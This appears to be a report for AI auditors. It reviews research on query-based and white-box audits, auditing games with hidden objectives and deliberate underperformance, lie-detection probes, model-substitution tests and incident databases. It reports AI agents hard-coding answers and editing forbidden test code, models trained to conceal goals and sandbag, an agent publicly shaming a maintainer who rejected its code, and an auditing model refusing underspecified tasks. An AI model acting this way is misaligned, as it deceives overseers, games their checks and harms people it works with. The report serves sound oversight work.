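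*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used a surrogate to choose which answers to grade when testing language models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. With reweighting, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters was good enough to guide tests of a model with 70 billion. The method performed poorly in one case, which the researchers traced to wrong labels in the dataset. Searching for surprising answers also turns up labelling mistakes, so an assessor should check the most heavily weighted failures by hand.

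Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in a random sample by searching in stages and multiplying the probabilities from each stage. They draw prompts at random from a fixed distribution, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations whose responses are at least as severe, and repeat. If three stages each keep the most severe tenth, and 30% of the final prompts produce responses past the assessor's severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03%.

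Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how likely models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were to produce extremely long responses. Because their prompts are artificial strings of words rather than anything users typed, they offer the figures for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Where adaptive search misleads

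Most of these results concern narrow properties that a program can score, such as the gap between two groups, whether an answer is correct or how long a response is. For a question such as whether a model conceals failed tasks, there is no large pool of labelled examples, and nobody knows in advance which surrogate would predict the answer. The betting tests still apply, because they need only a verdict on each run, but the savings from BAFA or adaptive benchmarks may not carry over.

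A surrogate that poorly resembles the system misdirects the search. In the audit of GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA had larger errors than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, so an assessor limited to 100 queries would have done better with ordinary sampling. BAFA's bounds also contained the true gap less often than they did for the hate-speech classifier. Retraining the surrogates after every round also takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for the independent auditors they want to help.

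An adaptive search can also reveal its purpose to a developer who sees the queries, because each query depends on what the assessor found interesting in the last answer. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, consider a company that follows the audit's running estimate and alters its answers to hide unfairness. Their method can tolerate this by using more queries, but only if each answer has a less than one-half chance of being corrupted. They also point out that an auditor who reconstructs a model to audit it then has a copy, which gives developers a reason to refuse this kind of audit.

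An assessor can limit all of these problems by drawing some of the queries at random before the search begins, for example 100 of 300, and mixing them in with the directed ones. The random queries give an estimate of the failure rate that needs no reweighting, and they make the purpose of the others harder to infer. They also test the surrogate. If they reveal a kind of failure that the search has missed, the assessor should stop relying on the surrogate and draw the remaining queries at random.

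## Experiments on how much access an audit needs

Well-chosen queries get more information from a model's outputs, but they cannot recover information that the outputs don't contain. Developers are reluctant to give outsiders deeper access, so an assessor who asks for it should know what it would add. Until recently, researchers mostly argued about this, but several groups have now measured it by giving assessors different levels of access to models with known faults.

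### Two positions on black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that assessors who can only send queries miss too much. These assessors' results depend on which inputs they think to try, and they can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A hiring system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer that knows the test can correct the answers to the test cases without fixing the reasoning. With white-box access, an assessor can search for failures more efficiently, study their causes, and train the model further to check for dormant abilities.

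Casper and colleagues also want assessors to see code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They propose protecting the developer's secrets by letting assessors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and a workable basis for most audits. Queries give evidence about the model that the developer will release, whereas models with the same training data or architecture can behave quite differently. A black-box test is also easy to repeat, exposes few secrets, and still works after the developer changes the architecture. Cen and Alur accept that it cannot reveal some things, such as what the developer intended and whether the developer followed good practice.

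To decide what further access an audit needs, they treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The assessor states the requirement, decides whether to presume that the system meets it, sets a tolerable rate of false alarms, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. An assessor who knows the characteristics of the applicants can estimate those rates from queries, so it isn't clear that deeper access would help. An audit of whether a model has really forgotten deleted personal data may need deeper access.

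The presumption also affects what the developer will share. If the assessor presumes that the system complies, the developer has no reason to hand over evidence that might prove otherwise. If the assessor presumes that it does not comply, the developer has to supply enough evidence to change the assessor's mind.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both accept that some audits need more than queries. But Cen and Alur go too far when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. The guarantee fails if the developer alters the answers or the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Casper and colleagues show which techniques each level of access makes possible, but not how much more access improves an audit.

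### Varying three resources at once

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the improvement on three tasks. For each task they trained a probe, a small neural network that plays the part of the assessor. They varied three things:

- access, from the model's final output, through its output probabilities or raw scores, to its hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output;
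- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use;
- computing power, meaning the number of parameters in the probe.

The researchers trained and scored probes at every combination of access level and number of queries, then drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If one curve includes both a probe with little access and many queries and a probe with deeper access and few queries, an assessor can make up for limited access with more queries, and the curve shows how many more are needed. If no number of queries makes up for the missing access, the assessor needs deeper access to reach the same performance.

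Two of the tasks use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure success. In lie detection, AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
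|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with the smallest probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Spotting altered responses | 1,500 small classifiers | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC, and each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 to AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 to AUROC |

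A fairness gap is the difference between two groups' average outputs, so an audit can measure it from outputs alone. The main difficulty is having too few of them. If an assessor sent 50 queries for each group and compared the two rates directly, the estimated gap would have a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

In the manipulation task, the developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input so that the decision flipped but the model's confidence stayed about the same. A yes or no alone does not reveal which input produced it, so probes given only the decision performed at chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the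 input, added another 0.05, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard.

An assessor with no internal access would have to rely on other protections, such as secret questions with known answers. The manipulation in this experiment was also fairly simple, because the internal values were real but came from the wrong input. A developer who fabricated the internal values too would be harder to catch, though Goyal and colleagues expect that faking many layers consistently is much more difficult than flipping an answer.

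### Lies of a familiar and an unfamiliar kind

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used published transcripts from four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

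With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, they reached 0.92, so one layer helped more than a 30-fold increase in transcripts. The probes did best, at 0.98, with both a hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between models. From the reply text alone, the AUROC was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral, a French company's model. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. For Mistral, the AUROC also kept improving with deeper layers, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access requirement based on one model may therefore be wrong for another.

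The researchers then tested the same probes on other kinds of lies. In one set, the model denied knowing something when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and in a third, it claimed the opposite of how it usually described itself. With full access and the most transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the unfamiliar kinds. When the model lied by choosing a different answer, the probes did no better than chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

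A drop in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.67 can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the assessor sets the threshold to catch 90% of lies. The probe then also flags about 2% of honest replies at an AUROC of 0.99, and about 75% at 0.67. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from about 40 to 1.2, so a flag barely raises the odds that a reply is a lie.

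More access and more data sometimes worsened detection of unfamiliar lies. Probes trained on hidden layers held steady on unfamiliar lies up to about 560 transcripts and then usually got worse, while they kept improving on familiar ones. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie. An assessor is usually looking for lies that nobody asked for and has no labelled examples of them, so performance on unfamiliar lies is the better guide to a real audit. A varied set of examples may help an assessor more than a large one.

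The experiment has other limits. The probes for the two classifier tasks learned from over 1,000 similar models with known answers, while an assessor of a proprietary system has one model and doesn't know the answer. Each model in the experiment also took only five inputs. The exchange rates depend on the probes, and another method might do better with the same resources. The researchers' curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which inflates the results for every combination, so a difference as small as 0.90 against 0.92 is weak evidence about any single audit.

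### Weights are little use without a way to compute

In Goyal and colleagues' study, computing power meant the size of a probe. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, instead varied whether the auditor, OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra, could run calculations. It audited small networks trained to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks contained a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two laboratory values were both high.

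Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights when it was given the weights as text and no tools. At 3,457 weights, it found the interaction between laboratory values in only one of three runs. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, even on networks with 38,401 weights. It also raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without a planted relationship. It did just as well when the calculator held only the network's predictions as when it held the weights.

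The instructions also affected how often Astra declined tasks. Given a one-sentence instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, usually because the request left something undefined. When the researchers told it to pick a sensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24. An assessor would have been wrong to attribute the refusals to a lack of ability or to too little access.

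Liu and Yang repeated the exercise with real data from a stroke trial in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026). They trained eight prediction models and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. Using queries alone, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 16 minutes. It also audited two models with access to their weights, but its descriptions were barely more accurate. A script written with knowledge of what kinds of flaw to look for found all 24.

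These prediction models had at most 25 inputs, and the auditor could query them almost without limit. A language model accepts any text, so queries alone cover much less of what it can do. Still, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. The audit looks for poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data for one task. The auditor tries to identify that task among 141 candidates by comparing the suspect model's output probabilities with those of the model it was trained from.

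This report classes the method as grey-box access, although the paper calls it black-box. On 108 poisoned models, adding internal states did not improve the audit. Internal signals ranked the right task in the top three every time only if the auditor could compare the suspect model with clean models that had gone through similar training, and an outsider is unlikely to have those. For this question, access to the earlier version of the model was more useful than access to the current model's internals.

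Internal access can also expose problems that a particular black-box test misses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tests for bias by changing a model's internal representations and observing whether its predictions change. It often found substantial bias where the black-box test found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so an assessor with only query access could have found the evidence by sending the right queries. These findings are compatible with the fairness result of Goyal and colleagues, who measured an average gap on a fixed population of inputs. Internal access is more useful to an assessor who is worried about bias in cases outside that population.

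### Games with a hidden fault

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden fault, and people who do not know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through a programming interface did not.

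People often use the game as evidence for white-box access, but its results can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data. Only one team was limited to queries, so who was on that team may also explain part of the difference.

Researchers at Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyze data and examine the model's internals. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that it solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many investigators in parallel with the same access and pooling their findings raised this to 42%, so the whole improvement came from more computing power and a better way of combining results.

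Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to avoid admitting it. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour.

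| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Special ways of prompting, used by the investigator itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same methods, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries from a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools needed no internal access, but they needed more than a chat window. For example, one let the investigator write the opening words of the model's answer, and another had the model continue a text outside the usual chat format. An assessor should check that the developer's interface allows this.

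White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by three to four points. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Tools failed for several reasons. The investigator often ignored them, and it never used the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The attempt to make models more honest led them to report faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted effort looking into these. In other cases, a tool pointed to the right evidence but the investigator misread it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable models may need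 less help to use the same tools. A human assessor with a week of access can run into the same problem if they ask for internal data that nobody on the team has practised using.

### Deliberate underperformance

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that conceal their abilities during tests. A team at the UK AI Security Institute, with outside collaborators, trained five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. A second team of three or four people had to identify those two. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each of them was underperforming on purpose and no more than 50% confident that any benign model was.

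In a practice game with simpler models and 40 person-hours, black-box methods mostly worked, although they missed one underperforming model. The main game allowed 160 person-hours, and the team could read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine activations. The team still classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three benign ones as underperforming.

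A deception probe on the activations correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but it also raised false alarms, and the team could not tell how much to trust it. In a further 80 person-hours, the team could train the models on a few correct answers to the test questions. It then classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were deliberately underperforming. Training on one correct example restored the full ability of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately. An assessor who only needs to know what a model can do can train it on a few worked examples and then measure its ability, without determining whether it had underperformed on purpose.

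The result comes from one team and ten models across both games, so it does not provide a reliable error rate. The models were also trained directly to underperform, and models that came to underperform without such training could be easier or harder to correct.

### False alarms

Deeper access gives an assessor more material that could look suspicious, and an assessor searching for an unknown fault has no obvious point at which to conclude that there is none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read responses from language models without knowing what, if anything, was wrong with them. When the instructions forbade the models to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of cases that an unaltered model had no hidden quirk. The auditor typically reported a goal of keeping users engaged, a description vague enough to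 fit almost any model. Under two other sets of instructions, the auditor was right about half the time.

In Liu and Yang's stroke study, Astra reported more problems in clean models (17.3 per run) than in flawed ones (10.0). Of 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed a test that was fixed in advance. Most of those described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. In 68 of the 69 runs where Astra found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so being first on the list does not prove that a problem is serious.

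An assessor can reduce false alarms by deciding before the audit how large a problem must be to report, and by testing each suspicion on new inputs. Including a model known to be sound also helps. Anthropic included two when it tested a light version of its own pre-release audit. A human auditor and an AI agent examined five models without knowing that three had been trained to sabotage the company's internal work and two were benign. An outside assessor can ask a developer to prepare a similar set. Examining it takes some of the available time, but it shows how often auditors miss a fault and how often they report one that doesn't exist.

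### What to request

Each question calls for different access, and for several of them the most useful item is something other than the weights.

| Question | What to request first | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system treat groups differently on average? | More queries | Hidden layers reduced the error very little |
| Has the developer altered the answers? | Activations, including the layer nearest the input | Yes-or-no outputs gave chance performance |
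| Is the model lying? | One hidden layer near the output, and examples of several kinds of lie | Further layers added little for most models, and probes did poorly on unfamiliar lies |
| Is the model hiding an ability? | Permission to train it on a few correct answers | One example restored full performance |
| Does it have a hidden aim or habit? | Control over the prompt format, many queries, and training data if possible | Varied prompts did better than internal tools |
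| Did corrupted training data change it? | Output probabilities from this model and from the one it was trained from | Internal states added nothing to this comparison |

In nearly all of these experiments, someone planted the fault or labelled the lies so that the results could be scored. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a fault changes a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a fault that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But the models in Taylor and colleagues' game may have been unusually hard to identify, because their makers were trying to win. The table is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask for than for predicting how well the audit will work.

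Questions about the company's conduct require documents and interviews, however much access the assessor has to the model. For other questions, the assessor can propose alternatives if the developer refuses the first request. A developer that won't release activations may agree to run the assessor's analysis on its own servers and return only the scores, which is close to what Casper and colleagues propose. For a fairness audit, the developer could offer a larger query budget instead. In an audit for altered answers, more queries would not be an adequate substitute if the assessor still saw only yes or no. The assessor should then drop the question or report that the audit could not answer it.

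## What the public product reveals without special access

Anyone with an account can test a released AI system, so an assessor should not use negotiated access for questions they could answer with an account. To find out whether a coding agent conceals failed tasks, for example, they can subscribe to it, give it 300 tasks it cannot complete, and read its reports. They can't learn from a subscription whether the company has noticed the same behaviour in the agents its own staff use.

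### What an account can settle

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists six kinds of audit for released systems, taken from a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A user account usually gives only black-box access, but that is enough to carry out part of each audit.

| Kind of audit | What an account can show | What needs the developer |
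|---|---|---|
| Functional | Success rates on realistic tasks | Success rates on customers' own work |
| Operational | Outages and slow responses | Logging and data pipelines |
| Human–AI interaction | How recruited volunteers rely on the answers | How the whole user base does |
| Safety and security | Whether the product resists misuse | Whether the model does so without its filters |
| Compliance | Whether outputs meet a rule | Whether staff followed required procedures |
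| Large-scale impact | Effects on people who share their records | Patterns across all users |

An assessor working alone has to choose the standard for a public test, and the developer may dispute it afterwards. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rates were higher for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups.

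A tool that predicts reoffending can treat two groups equally by one standard and unequally by another. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another. The tool flags 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second, and 80% of the flagged people in each group reoffend, so a flag is equally reliable for both. But among people who do not reoffend, the tool flags 20% of the first group (100 of 500) and only 5% of the second (40 of 800). Because the result depends on the standard, an assessor should publish the standard before running the test.

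### METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

METR's *Evaluation reports* lists which evaluations involved the developer, and marks those of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models "No company involvement". Anyone can download these open-weight models, but METR used copies hosted by other companies. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* and *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*, both from early 2025, reported no significant evidence of dangerous autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models.

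In June 2025, METR tested six models through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosting companies. Each model attempted 131 tasks eight times, for 1,048 runs per model. METR then estimated each model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon in minutes (uncertainty range) | Cheating attempts found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 2 (1 to 5) | 3 |
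| Qwen2.5-72B | 5 (2 to 11) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18 (9 to 35) | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 23 (11 to 42) | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27 (14 to 51) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 31 (13 to 64) | 15 |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes on the same measure. METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. The test separates DeepSeek-R1-0528 from the Qwen models, but the ranges are too wide to separate it from the other DeepSeek models.

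The same runs also gave evidence about propensity. An AI monitor looked for cheating, and METR read the transcripts that the monitor scored as most suspicious. Most of the agents that cheated had hard-coded the expected answers or altered the test code, which their instructions forbade them to change.

METR spent only about one working day per model trying to get its best performance, and warned that a model could have underperformed on purpose. An unreliable connection also prevented METR from giving Qwen2.5-72B a larger token budget. An assessor could run the same kind of test on a proprietary model already on sale. In either case, the result applies to the named model only if the service ran that model.

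### The model and the product

A public product combines a model with standing instructions, filters and often a router that decides which model answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine developers disclose about changes to these parts. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the system they are using is the one in the published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest because it names the fixed version it evaluated, but users still have to trust that the interface serves that version.

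A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. None of the seven developers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. The same model can also behave differently on different services. For example, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter by default that OpenAI's own interface does not have.

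When the public product refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from a filter rather than the model. This matters only if the assessor wants to know what would happen if the filter failed, not what an ordinary user can obtain.

Some changes in a product's behavior are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody detected them for weeks. An assessor should record the date, version name and settings of every run, and repeat a small set of control questions throughout the test.

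### Testing whether the model is the one claimed

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a service's answers with a reference sample from the claimed model. They send both the same 25 prompts, about ten times each, and count how many positions in two answers match. The test then calculates

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the service − 2 × similarity between them

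If both sets of answers come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the assessor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance after each shuffle.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. The rate was nearly 100% when a model was replaced with one from another family. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test does not show why, but possible causes include compression, different settings and a substitute model.

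A provider can also save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test for this that runs the claimed model locally and scores how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. After adjusting for the service's settings, the test counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. It flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When the researchers adjusted Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of settings honest services might use, it never detected a provider substituting another model for 10% of requests.

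Both tests are harder to apply to proprietary models because outsiders don't have the weights to use as a reference. An assessor checking another company's service can use the developer's own interface instead. But if the developer itself sends some requests to a cheaper model, the reference contains the same mixture and the comparison shows no difference.

The assessor can still test whether a service has changed since an earlier date. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts that a model is almost equally likely to answer with either of two first words. A small change to the model usually makes one of those words disappear. An unchanged model would give the same word three times in a row on one such prompt 25% of the time. Only about once in 1,000 checks would it do so on all five of the prompts they use.

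In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues instead send a single letter and track the probabilities of the first token in the reply. Some public interfaces return these probabilities, which gives an assessor a little grey-box access without negotiation. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned them.

| Test | Reference | Queries to the service | Result in controlled trials |
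|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the claimed model | About 250 | Median detection rate of 77% for compressed or watermarked models |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | 200 | At a 10% substitution rate, detection rate of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings |
| Evenly split prompts | The service's earlier answers | 15 per check, after a search for prompts | AUROC of 0.90 for small changes |
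| Output probabilities | The service's earlier probabilities | 10 per check | AUROC of 0.92 for small changes |

In one of its two request formats, API-TAIL completely missed one substitute, an older Qwen model from the developer's own platform. Doubling the queries to 400 did not help.

Monitoring with the last two tests suggests that silent changes are fairly common. The evenly split prompts revealed lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One of these changes matched a public notice that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Output probabilities indicated 37 changes across 189 services in just over four months. The first study chose cheap services, so its rate may not hold for the most expensive proprietary models. Neither test shows whether a change made the model more dangerous.

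Researchers are also developing ways to check which model a closed product is running. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the tools that models choose when working as agents, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested. The paper warns that text-based checks can wrongly flag honest providers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses the reasoning summaries that some products display.

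Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models sold by three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official interface and about 37% through the resellers. The resold models' measured harmfulness ranged from below the official models' to nearly twice as high. A safety finding made through a reseller may therefore apply to the wrong model, so an assessor should buy access from the developer or a documented partner.

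### Terms of service, bans and rate limits

Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere forbids benchmarking outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit certain competitive uses, which might cover some evaluations. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under such a clause in 2025, although OpenAI is a direct competitor rather than an independent assessor.

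*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often say they support independent research without stating when it would break their rules. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that the image-generation company Midjourney had banned an outside tester named Southen three times, which cost Southen nearly $300. The first ban came within eight hours of Southen investigating the product and posting the results.

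Companies now ban accounts on a very large scale. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months by Anthropic's count. These figures cover bans for all causes and don't show how many affected researchers. But an assessor whose questions resemble misuse could lose their account halfway through a test. Before sending such questions, they can ask the developer for written permission and an assurance that it won't suspend the account for agreed tests. This is far easier for the developer to grant than deeper access. The assessor should also put the questions in random order, so that the ones answered are still a random sample if the test ends early.

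Rate limits can make a test last long enough for the system to change partway through. If an assessor needs 3,000 runs and the limit allows 130 long tasks a day, the test takes just over three weeks, about as long as the period in which 8 of the 53 monitored services changed. The results could then come from two different systems. If the control questions show a change, the assessor should report the runs before and after it separately. Choosing queries based on earlier answers can shorten the test.

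### Incident records as a source of questions

Public complaints can suggest questions nobody had thought to ask. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots or shared transcripts of AI systems acting deceptively or against instructions. They collected 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026, and an AI filter kept 183,420. A second AI model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5.

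In the highest-scoring incident, the maintainer of a widely used software library rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent then published a blog post shaming the maintainer. An assessor could turn this into a test by having an agent submit work to a simulated project, rejecting the work, and seeing what the agent does next.

About three quarters of the incidents scored only 5, which means that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were doubts about the report. Screenshots are much easier to fake than links to the original conversation. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. The rise in incidents may reflect worse behaviour or more people using agents, since nobody knows how many uses the incidents came from.

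Incident databases have their own bias toward dramatic harms. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six steps that an incident must pass. Someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and then the report must reach the database and be judged in scope. Suppose a dramatic harm has an 80% chance of passing each step and a diffuse one has a 50% chance. About 26% of the dramatic incidents would enter the database but only 1.6% of the diffuse ones, so the dramatic harm would look about 17 times as common even if both were equally frequent.

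According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on media coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the databases also under-count harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence. Failures that a system successfully conceals are even less likely to appear, because users can't report a failure they never learn about. An assessor can use the databases to find questions, but should not rank dangers by the number of entries or treat a lack of entries as evidence of safety.

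Public incident records seldom show why something happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, and that outsiders cannot analyse the reports developers keep private. An assessor may be able to reproduce a failure through the public product, but will need the developer's records to find out when staff first knew about it.

### Sorting the questions

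An assessor cannot use public evidence to examine unreleased models, the company's internal use of AI, the full training data, or the records of the systems that monitor the company's agents. For every other question, the assessor should first ask whether an ordinary customer could find the answer. If so, the assessor should answer the question through public testing and leave it out of the negotiated scope. If a customer could find only part of the answer, the assessor should test that part first and use the result to narrow the private question.

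| Public finding | Private question |
|---|---|
| The agent concealed 12 of 300 failed tasks | Did the company's own monitoring catch the same behaviour, and when? |
| The product refused every dangerous request | Does the model also refuse with the filters off? |
| Answers changed in May under the same model name | What changed, and did the company repeat its safety tests? |
| Several users reported deleted files | How many such reports does the company hold, and what cause did it find? |

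These private questions are easier to answer than a general request for information about concealment or filters, because each is about a particular record or test. They also help the assessor judge the developer's honesty, because the assessor already knows part of the answer.

Public testing can also save time before a release. An assessor who expects a week with an unreleased model can write and debug tests on its predecessor beforehand. They can then spend the week running the same scenarios on the new model, with the old model's results as a baseline, provided the developer supplies the same tools and settings.

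## Published lists of questions for AI companies

Public testing leaves some questions that only the developer can answer, such as how its staff use unreleased models. Several organisations, including a government institute, an industry body, outside testers and a campaigning non-profit, have published lists of such questions, but they disagree about what to ask first.

### What each body puts first

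The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, chose its early tests. It tested the systems most likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and concentrated on four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, AI agents that act on their own, and safeguards. It chose areas where the potential harm was greatest, where a government had special expertise, and where nobody else was already working.

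The institute tested models before and after release. It hoped eventually to retest them whenever the risk might have risen, for example when a developer added web search to a released model or outside researchers found a better way to draw out a model's abilities.

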